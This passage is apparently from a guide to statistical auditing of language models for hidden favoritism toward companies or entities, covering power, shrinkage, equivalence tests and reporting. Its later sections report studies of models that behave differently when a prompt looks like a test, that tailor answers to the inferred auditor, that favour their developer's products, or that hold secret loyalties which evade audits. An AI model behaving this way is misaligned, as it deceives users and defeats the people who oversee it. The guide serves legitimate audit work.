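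The four formulations varied whether the prompt included worked examples and whether the labels were words or numbers. These choices slightly changed the size of the biases but never their direction. The task mattered more, with Israel averaging 0.15 on three of the tasks but −0.43 when the models judged violations of international law.

To check that the synthetic templates were realistic, Elbouanani and colleagues repeated the measurement on real news, social media posts and fact-checked statements. The entities' scores on real and synthetic text correlated at between 0.57 and 0.98, depending on the model, language and data set.

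With so many data points, almost any difference would be statistically significant, so the researchers treated each entity, rather than each data point, as one observation. This suits claims about groups, such as Western countries, but an auditor who suspects a bias involving one company also needs to know how far companies usually are from the average.

Much of that spread has nothing to do with loyalty. Google had the highest score of any company, although the models came from Meta, Alibaba, Cohere and Mistral. Elbouanani and colleagues suggest that low scores for firms such as PDVSA, Venezuela's state oil company, reflect widely reported controversies. The politicians whom the models treated most alike were often little-known people who shared a first name, such as Piotr Zgorzelski and Piotr Grzymowicz. Researchers who look for loyalties inside a model may also find it hard to distinguish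 them from ordinary knowledge about an entity, according to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*.

### Why more queries cannot make a small effect unusual

Suppose the favoritism effects of ordinary payroll companies, each measured against the average company, have a standard deviation of three points. A five-point effect is then 1.7 standard deviations from the average. Among 100 ordinary companies, about five would be favored by at least five points, and about five would be disfavored by at least that much.

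The audit with 346 templates has a standard error of 1.1 points for each company. Testing each company against zero would flag about 21 of 100 ordinary companies, even with the Bonferroni correction. The model does treat those companies differently, so these would not be false alarms in the usual sense. With more queries, the audit would flag more of the ordinary companies, and eventually nearly all of them.

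The auditor should instead ask whether a company's effect is unusual among comparable companies. The standard deviation for this comparison combines the spread among companies with the standard error. It is 3.2 points with 346 templates and 3.0 with unlimited queries, so a five-point effect is at most 1.7 standard deviations. Even with unlimited queries, 80 percent power would require an effect of 8.4 points for a company named in advance, and 13 points for any one of 100 companies.

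The same problem affects the original audit with a single control. The difference between two ordinary companies would have a standard deviation of 4.2 points, so about one pair in four would differ by five points or more. A significant five-point gap between Northgate and Ellerby would therefore be real, but gaps of that size would be common between ordinary companies.

One remedy is to compare companies that are more alike. *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2023) analyzed about 84,000 fictitious job applications to large US employers, half with distinctively Black names and half with distinctively white ones, and found that industry explained roughly half of the variation in discrimination between employers. If industry and size explained half of the variance among payroll companies, the remaining standard deviation would be 2.1 points, and a five-point effect would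 be 2.4 standard deviations from the mean.

Other models can also serve as controls. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models about 42 categories of brands. On average, the most common choice in a category received well over half of the answers that recommended a brand. A strong preference for one running shoe is therefore weak evidence of loyalty if models from every developer share it. However, Anthropic's models recommended Claude as an AI assistant in 92 percent of answers, compared with 15 percent for other developers' models. Quality alone can't explain that gap, since all the models were judging the same product. But Google's models recommended Google's search engine and browser less often than other developers' models did.

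For each company, Finke and Casper estimated how much more favorably its models discussed stories about that company than other stories, after allowing for how all the models treated each story. On a scale where 1 is the maximum possible favoritism, the estimates were 0.15 for xAI, 0.08 for DeepSeek, 0.05 for Anthropic and 0.04 for OpenAI. But their statistical model has no term for favoritism that varies between stories or templates, so the intervals around these estimates are probably too narrow to apply to new stories. This matters most for DeepSeek, which had few stories.

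### Measuring the ordinary spread

Geneticists face a similar problem when they test thousands of genes at once. If no gene has an effect, the estimates divided by their standard errors should have a standard deviation of 1. *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (2008) shows real data sets in which the middle of the distribution is clearly wider or narrower than that. It fits a normal curve, called the empirical null, to the middle of the distribution and judges individual genes against that curve. The fitted standard deviation is 1.33 in a gene-expression example from *Conformalized Multiple Testing under Unknown Null Distribution with Symmetric Errors* (2025), and it would be about 2.8 in the 100-company audit.

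The method needs many cases. *Size, power and false discovery rates* (2007) recommends at least hundreds for a closely related calculation, so a list of 100 companies is small. Auditors with short lists can use entities that nobody has a motive to favor as controls. *Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing Using Internal Negative Controls with An Application to Proteomics* (2023) takes the equivalent approach with proteins. A normal curve fit its controls poorly, so it used their observed distribution. With 20 controls, an ordinary target would have the highest estimate of all 21 entities about one time in 21. Twenty controls are therefore just enough to test one target at the one-sided 5 percent level, but far too few to test a list of 100.

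The auditor must keep the same controls in every template. *PowerBench* includes a comparison between two neutral countries, in which the average bias beyond chance was close to zero. But the countries changed from prompt to prompt, so a model's preferences among them canceled out. Martorell and colleagues explain that this comparison checks whether the statistic is calibrated and does not test for bias among neutral countries.

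### Shrinkage and the single outlier

A mixed model can treat the companies themselves as random effects, drawn from a population with variance $\tau^2$. It then pulls each estimate toward the average, which is called shrinkage:

$$\text{shrunken estimate} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\mathrm{SE}^2}\times\text{estimate}.$$

With a $\tau$ of 3 points and 346 templates, an estimate of 5 points shrinks to 4.4 points. With only 20 templates, the standard error is 4.8 points and the same estimate shrinks to 1.4 points, because most of it is probably noise.

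Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that shrinkage can make corrections such as Bonferroni's unnecessary. These corrections widen the intervals without changing the estimates, while shrinkage moves the estimates toward each other. Shrinkage also helps with ranking, since the highest raw estimates often belong to companies whose estimates are too high by chance.

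Kline and colleagues used shrinkage to grade 97 employers. Although they sent up to 1,000 applications to each, the individual estimates were too noisy for a full ranking. They required roughly 80 percent confidence before ranking one employer below another, and could justify only four grades.

Shrinkage is risky when the auditor is looking for one extreme case. Suppose the model favors one company by 15 points and the others vary as before. With 20 templates, an estimate of 15 points shrinks to 4.3, which looks ordinary. The formula assumes that company effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three points, so it treats most of the 15 points as noise. With 346 templates, the estimate shrinks only to 13.

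An outlier can also inflate the estimated spread, which makes the outlier harder to detect. In a list of 20 companies, one 15-point outlier would raise the estimated standard deviation from 3 to about 4.5 points. It would then appear only about three standard deviations from the average instead of five.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a paper on evaluating language models, shows how pooling can remove exceptions. It tested nine comparisons separately and concluded that the effect was negligible in six, with three undecided. After pooling, it concluded that the effect was negligible in all nine, and the estimate that changed most was one of the three undecided ones. That conclusion may be right when all nine measure nearly the same thing, but a secret loyalty is by definition an exception, so pooling could remove the effect an audit is meant to find.

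An auditor looking for such an exception should judge each company against a spread estimated from the other companies, or from the central bulk of them. Assuming a distribution with heavier tails than the bell curve also shrinks extreme estimates less. With any of these methods, the audit report should also give the unshrunken estimates.

### Keeping shared templates together in the analysis

When companies share templates, their estimates are not independent. A wording that stresses reliability might help all the large suppliers at once. *PowerBench* deals with the same problem by resampling whole prompts. Each time Martorell and colleagues draw a prompt, they take its answers from every language, nationality pairing and model, up to 648 answers in all.

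An auditor can resample whole templates as in the pilot, keeping each template's answers about all 100 companies together and recalculating every company's difference from the pool. Drawing templates separately for each company would bring back the wording variance that sharing templates had removed. With 100 templates, 20 repeats and 20 controls, separate draws would give a standard error of 2.5 points instead of 1.3. Resampling only the individual answers within each template would give 1.0, which is too small because it leaves out the wording-by-entity variance.

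Whole-template resampling can also replace the Bonferroni correction. In each resample, the auditor takes each company's deviation from its original estimate, divides it by that company's standard error, and records the largest absolute result across companies. The 95th percentile of these maxima is the cutoff for the whole list. It can be lower than Bonferroni's 3.48 when related companies' scores rise and fall together, because 100 correlated tests are less likely to produce at least one false alarm than 100 independent tests.

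## Checking the audit and reporting what a null result rules out

An audit may find no favoritism because the model treats the companies alike or because the audit was too weak to detect a difference. Vohra and Ravikiran's September 2026 audit of hiring, lending and medical triage decisions shows how to tell these explanations apart. It found no significant bias, and the researchers then checked in several ways how much bias they could have missed.

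### Thirty-six comparisons without a significant result

In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) had 14 models judge requests for financial aid. The models favored minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time but penalized some minority groups when they ranked requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and triage. For each domain, they combined 12 fictitious applications with 40 names that signal race and gender. Five models rated the applications, made yes-or-no decisions on them or ranked them. The audit took 40,726 requests to the models, including additional checks.

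The plan listed 36 comparisons of three racial groups with White applicants and of women with men, across three domains and three formats. None was significant after correction for multiple tests. The main test, which the researchers fixed before collecting data, was for the reversal among Black applicants in hiring. The estimate was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from −0.15 to 0.17. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that this interval includes a reversal as large as Lukk's, so this test alone can't rule it out.

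### Planting an effect of known size

To check that their analysis could find a bias, they added artificial disparities to the triage rankings and ran the analysis again.

| Planted disparity | Recovered disparity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis clearly detected the two larger planted disparities, but the intervals for the two smaller ones included zero. The largest ranking disparity in Lukk's study was 0.067 positions, close to the sizes the analysis could not reliably detect. The planted disparities therefore show that the analysis works, but not that it can detect an effect as small as the one in dispute. The researchers also gave Lukk's original aid requests to their five models. Both estimates had the same sign as Lukk's, but both intervals again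 included zero.

The auditor of Northgate can add a known five-point effect by changing a random tenth of Northgate's "no" answers to "yes". With 2,000 answers, about half of them "no", this changes about 100 answers. The estimate should rise by five points, give or take one. If it falls, the code probably subtracts the companies' "yes" rates in the wrong order.

This checks the analysis but not the collection of answers. To check both, the auditor can run some templates with an added instruction to favor Northgate and see whether the audit detects the effect. However, a preference produced by an explicit instruction may be easier to detect than one produced by training.

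### Why "not significant" does not mean "no favoritism"

Lakens (2017) warns in *Equivalence Tests* that researchers often conclude from a nonsignificant result that an effect is absent. Such a result is stronger evidence against an effect when the test has more power. Suppose half of all models favor Northgate by five points and the other half have no favoritism. An audit with 10 templates and 200 repeats misses a five-point effect three times out of four, so a nonsignificant result lowers the probability of favoritism only from 50 to 44 percent. A nonsignificant result from an audit with 100 templates and 20 repeats lowers it to 16 percent.

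No statistical test can confirm that an effect is exactly zero, as *Making 'null effects' informative* explains, but a test can show that the effect is too small to matter. For example, patients with back pain begin to feel slightly better when their pain differs by 9 millimeters on a 100-millimeter scale. Researchers who rule out a difference at least that large between two treatments can consider them equivalent in practice.

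To rule out an effect of a given size, auditors usually use the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST). The auditor sets a margin, here five points in either direction, then tests whether the effect is significantly below +5 points and whether it is significantly above −5. If both tests are significant at the 5 percent level, the auditor can rule out an effect of five points or more. This is the same as checking whether the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and +5 points.

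With 100 templates and 20 repeats, the standard error is 1.73 points. An estimate of 1.5 points would be 3.5 points, or 2.02 standard errors, below the upper margin. The one-sided *p*-value would be 0.023. The estimate would be further from the lower margin, so both tests would be significant. The table shows results for other estimates and another design.

| Design | Estimate | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
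|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 20 repeats | 1.5 points | −1.9 to 4.9 | −1.4 to 4.4 | Rules out five points or more |
| 100 templates, 20 repeats | 3.0 points | −0.4 to 6.4 | 0.1 to 5.9 | Undecided |
| 100 templates, 20 repeats | 4.0 points | 0.6 to 7.4 | 1.1 to 6.9 | Favoritism, possibly above five points |
| 10 templates, 200 repeats | 1.5 points | −6.3 to 9.3 | −4.9 to 7.9 | Undecided |

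The result in the second row is not significant, but it does not rule out a five-point effect. With ten templates, the 90 percent interval extends more than six points on each side of the estimate, so even an estimate of zero could not rule out a five-point effect unless the templates happened to vary less than expected.

An equivalence test needs its own power calculation. With 100 templates, the test will rule out a five-point effect 78 percent of the time if the true effect is zero and 71 percent of the time if it is one point. Reaching 80 percent power when the true effect is zero takes about 105 templates, compared with 97 for detecting a five-point effect.

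Pooling repeats causes false positives in a significance test, and it also makes an equivalence test rule out real effects too often. If the auditor used the pooled standard error with ten templates, the equivalence test would wrongly rule out a true five-point effect about 21 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

### Margins and detection floors in the hiring audit

Vohra and Ravikiran used Lukk's published disparities as equivalence margins, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings. The hiring estimate was 0.047 rating points in favor of Black applicants, with a 95 percent interval from 0.002 to 0.092. The upper bound from the equivalence test was 0.084, just inside the margin. The models may therefore favor Black applicants slightly in this format, but probably by less than Lukk found.

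The first estimate from the hiring rankings was too imprecise to rule anything out. The researchers then added 600 sets of four applicants to the original 150, which lowered the bound to 0.052 positions. They had set the margin beforehand, but they report that they decided to collect more data after seeing the first estimate. An auditor who keeps adding data until an equivalence test succeeds will wrongly rule out real effects more than 5 percent of the time, so auditors should specify in advance when they may collect more data.

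They also reported a detection floor for each domain, meaning its smallest detectable effect:

| Domain | Ratings, in points (margin 0.090) | Rankings, in positions (margin 0.067) |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.064 | 0.074 |
| Lending | 0.042 | 0.132 |
| Triage | 0.026 | 0.232 |

For rankings in lending and triage, the 90 percent intervals extend about 0.08 and 0.14 positions on either side of the estimate. Both distances exceed the margin, so no estimate could have ruled out a penalty of the size Lukk found. In hiring, the detection floor is slightly above the margin, but the test could still succeed because the estimate was close to zero. The floor is useful for planning an audit, and the confidence interval shows what the completed audit has ruled out.

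The yes-or-no decisions in hiring look far more precise than the ratings and rankings. The difference between Black and White applicants was −0.2 percentage points, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.2. The reported standard error was 0.17 points, but 600 independent answers per group would give about 2.9. The models ran at temperature zero, where most applications probably received the same decision under every name. Temperature zero can also hide a gap in the underlying probabilities, so the narrow interval may not hold for a product that runs at a higher temperature.

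### What the intervals leave out

Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their equivalence bounds include no variance between runs. Any random variation that affects each answer separately is already part of the scatter in the data. But a change in the provider's software could shift many answers in one run together, and nobody can measure that from a single run. If the estimated disparity in ratings varied between runs with a standard deviation of only about 0.013 points, the bound would reach the margin of 0.090. Repeating the audit on several days would show whether the estimate varies that much.

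The evidence on wording is also limited. The researchers tried only two paraphrases of the instructions, both in hiring. One produced the false effect of −0.32 points described earlier, which fell to −0.01 when they compared the same applications. Even under the original wording, the applications that the faulty schedule paired with Black names had an average rating of 2.96, while those it paired with White names averaged 3.39. A new round in which every application had the same number of names from each group gave an effect of +0.01.

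More queries on the faulty schedule would only have made the false effect look more certain. An auditor should therefore check that every subset is balanced, as well as the whole audit. The corrected intervals for the two paraphrases still include shifts of 0.07 or 0.08 points, so they do not show that wording is unimportant.

The advantage of being listed first did not distort the comparison between racial groups, because each race appeared in each position equally often. If a ranking audit always listed Northgate first, the same advantage would look like favoritism toward Northgate.

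### Prompts that differ by mistake

A matched design works only if the prompts are identical apart from the name. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, examined a widely used discrimination dataset in which a language model wrote a separate prompt for each combination of race, gender and age. They divided its 9,450 prompts into 1,890 groups that should have differed only by race. After they removed the mentions of race and corrected the indefinite articles, the prompts in 1,729 groups (91 percent) still differed.

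Some differences were just typing errors, but others could affect a decision. One scenario described 60-year-old military recruits as "young", "elderly" or "not young", depending on race and gender. In another, the version about a Native American woman had five typing errors and the version about a White man had none. Two scenarios also broke the rule that "yes" should be the favorable answer. One of them asked whether to suspend a person's account.

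The error can go in either direction. If the differences are random, they add noise that shrinks with more templates. If the model that wrote the prompts tends to describe one group more favorably, the audit measures both models' biases together, and more templates from the same source will not remove the prompt writer's bias.

Christian and Mazor made their prompts practical to check by writing each scenario once as a template, with gaps for race, gender and pronouns. They estimate that one person can check the 70 templates in less than two hours, whereas few teams could read all 9,450 prompts. An auditor can also replace both company names in the finished prompts with the same placeholder and have a program confirm that the two prompts in each pair are then identical.

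### Templates with a common source

Templates written by one person or one model tend to be similar in style. If they are all formal, for example, and the tested model favors Northgate more in formal contexts, the estimate will be too high for ordinary users. A different shared style could make the estimate too low.

Suppose the gap between the companies varies across generators with a standard deviation of three points. If all 100 templates come from one generator, the true standard error for a claim about wordings in general is 3.5 points instead of 1.7. The t-test can't detect this extra error, because all the templates share the same shift. Adding templates from the same generator would never bring the standard error below three points. Dividing the 100 templates among four generators would lower it to 2.3 points.

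Lukk wrote all 75 templates by hand to keep language-model biases out of them, and checked their length and content against 1.3 million real fundraising campaigns. Using several writers or real user questions would be even safer.

Templated text may also exaggerate effects. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activations which group a sentence mentioned. When they replaced templated sentences with more natural paraphrases, the separation between the groups fell by roughly half. For gender in Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 8.3 to 2.8. This separation is in the models' activations, not their answers, so the drop doesn't show that favoritism would also halve. It is still a reason to include some natural text in an audit before quoting an effect size.

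### Formats that hide a preference

Each question in the Northgate audit is about one company. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) found that questions about one option at a time reveal much less bias than direct comparisons. It measured gender preferences on a scale from −1 to 1. In a test based on stereotypes from Reddit, its ten main models scored between 0.51 and 0.82 when they had to choose between a stereotypical statement and its opposite. When the same models judged each statement separately, their scores were within 0.16 of zero.

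The gap disappeared when the prompt contained enough information to determine the right answer. The payroll question contains almost no information about either company, so the gap may well appear there too. An audit that finds no favoritism in separate questions could therefore underestimate the bias that appears when a user asks the model to choose between Northgate and Ellerby.

Allowing a neutral answer does not solve the problem. On two of the benchmarks, most of the models chose "prefer not to answer" in more than 80 percent of comparisons. The share of neutral answers poorly predicted how biased the remaining choices were.

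### Models that react to the audit

If a model behaves more carefully when a prompt looks like a test, an audit will usually underestimate the bias. Lukk asked models to divide $10,000 among several applicants. When the requests differed only in the applicants' names, the average racial disparity was $36. The disparity rose to $121 when the applicants also had different stories, which made the comparison less obvious.

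Vohra and Ravikiran showed models their own earlier requests and asked what the requests were for. When a request presented one application under four names, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89 percent of the time. They did so for only 2 percent of requests that mixed different applications and for none that contained a single application. Models may therefore be less likely to recognize a bias test when asked about Northgate and Ellerby separately, even if separate questions also reveal less bias.

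The way the researchers asked made a large difference. When they offered a list of possible purposes, the models identified 70 percent of the mixed requests as fairness tests. But the models also chose that answer for 74 percent of similar requests that contained no demographic comparison, so the list probably suggested it.

Recognizing a test is also separate from behaving differently in one. The models tied applications that differed only by name, but they also tied every set that differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood, so the ties between names may not have been an attempt to hide a preference. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that test-like prompts change measured gender bias, and argues that such prompts may resemble bias tests in the training data. In that case, a model could change its answers without knowing that it was being tested.

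The direction of the error is not certain either. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that measured bias may be too low if a model recognizes the test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that the effect of this recognition differs between models in size and direction. According to a study cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested.

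Auditors should at least avoid asking for fairness in the prompt. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had coding agents grade texts that all came from one model but were labeled with different models' names. Anthropic's Claude Code scored texts higher when they were labeled with the name of an older Claude model than when they were labeled GPT-4o. An instruction to rate fairly removed Claude Code's bias but not that of OpenAI's Codex, so an audit that included this instruction would have missed Claude Code's bias.

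### Models that adapt to the person asking

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, asked six models questions from political surveys and varied only how the asker described themselves. The study covers 30,990 responses. On the 500 most partisan questions with survey benchmarks, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats 70 to 77 percent of the time when the prompt did not describe the asker. This share fell by 28 to 62 percentage points when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose by only 10 to 17 points when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

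One explanation is that models already assume a progressive asker. In a follow-up test without any description of the asker, the models said 75 percent of the time that the asker wanted the answer typical of Democrats. Törnberg and Schimmel caution that such statements may not show what causes the answers. They recommend varying the asker's identity and reporting the results separately.

In a favoritism audit, the error depends on who the user seems to be. The model might favor Northgate more when the user seems to work there and less when the user seems to work for a competitor. A change that affects both companies equally cancels out. To check for other changes, the auditor could use each of the 100 templates with two types of asker and collect 10 answers per company for each type. The audit would estimate the average effect as precisely as before, but it could reliably detect a change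 in favoritism between the two types of asker only if the change were about eight points or more.

### Changes in the served model

Providers can also change a model while an audit is running. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 access points from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. All but three involved models with openly available weights, which users might expect to be more stable. Changes to a product's standing instructions can also affect an audit. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists three incidents in 2025 in which modified instructions affected Grok on X.

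Suppose an auditor finishes all the Northgate queries before starting on Ellerby, and an update between them raises the yes rate for every company by ten points. The audit would show a false ten-point bias against Northgate. An update that lowered the yes rate would create false favoritism toward Northgate. Running the queries in random order, as in the pilot, prevents both errors, although the result is then an average over two versions of the model.

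The auditor can detect some changes by repeating a small set of prompts throughout the audit. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) compares the answers to a fixed set of prompts over time. If the answers change, the auditor should analyze the periods before and after the change separately.

### When the behavior never appears

Some audits look for an action that should never occur, such as inventing a criminal record for one of Northgate's competitors. If *n* independent answers contain no such action, the upper 95 percent limit for its rate is

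$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives this formula for medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. The limit is roughly 3/*n*, which *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* calls the rule of three.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested each of their fixed auditing methods with ten prompts and three repeats. If such a test finds nothing and all 30 answers are independent, the behavior could still occur in up to 9.5 percent of answers. If the three repeats always agree, the test contains only ten independent observations and the limit rises to 25.9 percent. The true limit is between the two and depends on how strongly the repeats are correlated.

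With 100 templates and 20 repeats of each, the upper limit on the rate for Northgate is 0.15 percent if all 2,000 answers are independent and 3.0 percent if repeats always agree. Ruling out a rate above 1 percent without relying on repeats would take 299 different prompts. These limits apply only to prompts like those in the audit, and averaging over ordinary wordings can miss a loyalty that appears only under narrow conditions.

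### What the report should state

Auditors should fix the analysis before they see the answers, because the choice of statistical model can change the result. Vohra and Ravikiran first analyzed their additional ranking data with a model that included random effects for names. The interval was five times as wide as the one from the original sample, despite four times as much data. They then used one simpler method for all the samples, and the interval narrowed as the data grew. Their explanation for the change is convincing, but an auditor who preferred a particular conclusion could switch methods in the same way.

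For the Northgate audit, a report with an estimate of 1.5 points might read:

> We queried [model and version] through [provider] on [dates], with reasoning off and at temperature 1, the product's default. Four writers produced 100 paraphrases of one payroll question, and we used each paraphrase with both company names, Northgate and Ellerby. We sent each version 20 times, in separate conversations and in random order, for a total of 4,000 queries. We counted refusals as unfavorable and also report them separately. Before collecting data, we chose a t-test on the 100 per-paraphrase differences and an equivalence margin of five percentage points. The design could detect an effect of 4.9 points with 80 percent power. The sampling variance was 0.20 and the wording-by-entity variance was 0.005 (95 percent interval 0.002 to 0.010). The yes rate was 1.5 points higher for Northgate (95 percent interval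 −1.9 to 4.9). An equivalence test ruled out a difference of five points or more in either direction (*p* = 0.023). The result applies to this question, these settings and wordings like ours. We have published the prompts, answers and code, and list all changes to the plan.

If the same estimate came from ten templates with 200 repeats, the result would be inconclusive, because the difference could be as large as nine points. Hai and Li recommend describing such results as "underpowered", not "unbiased".
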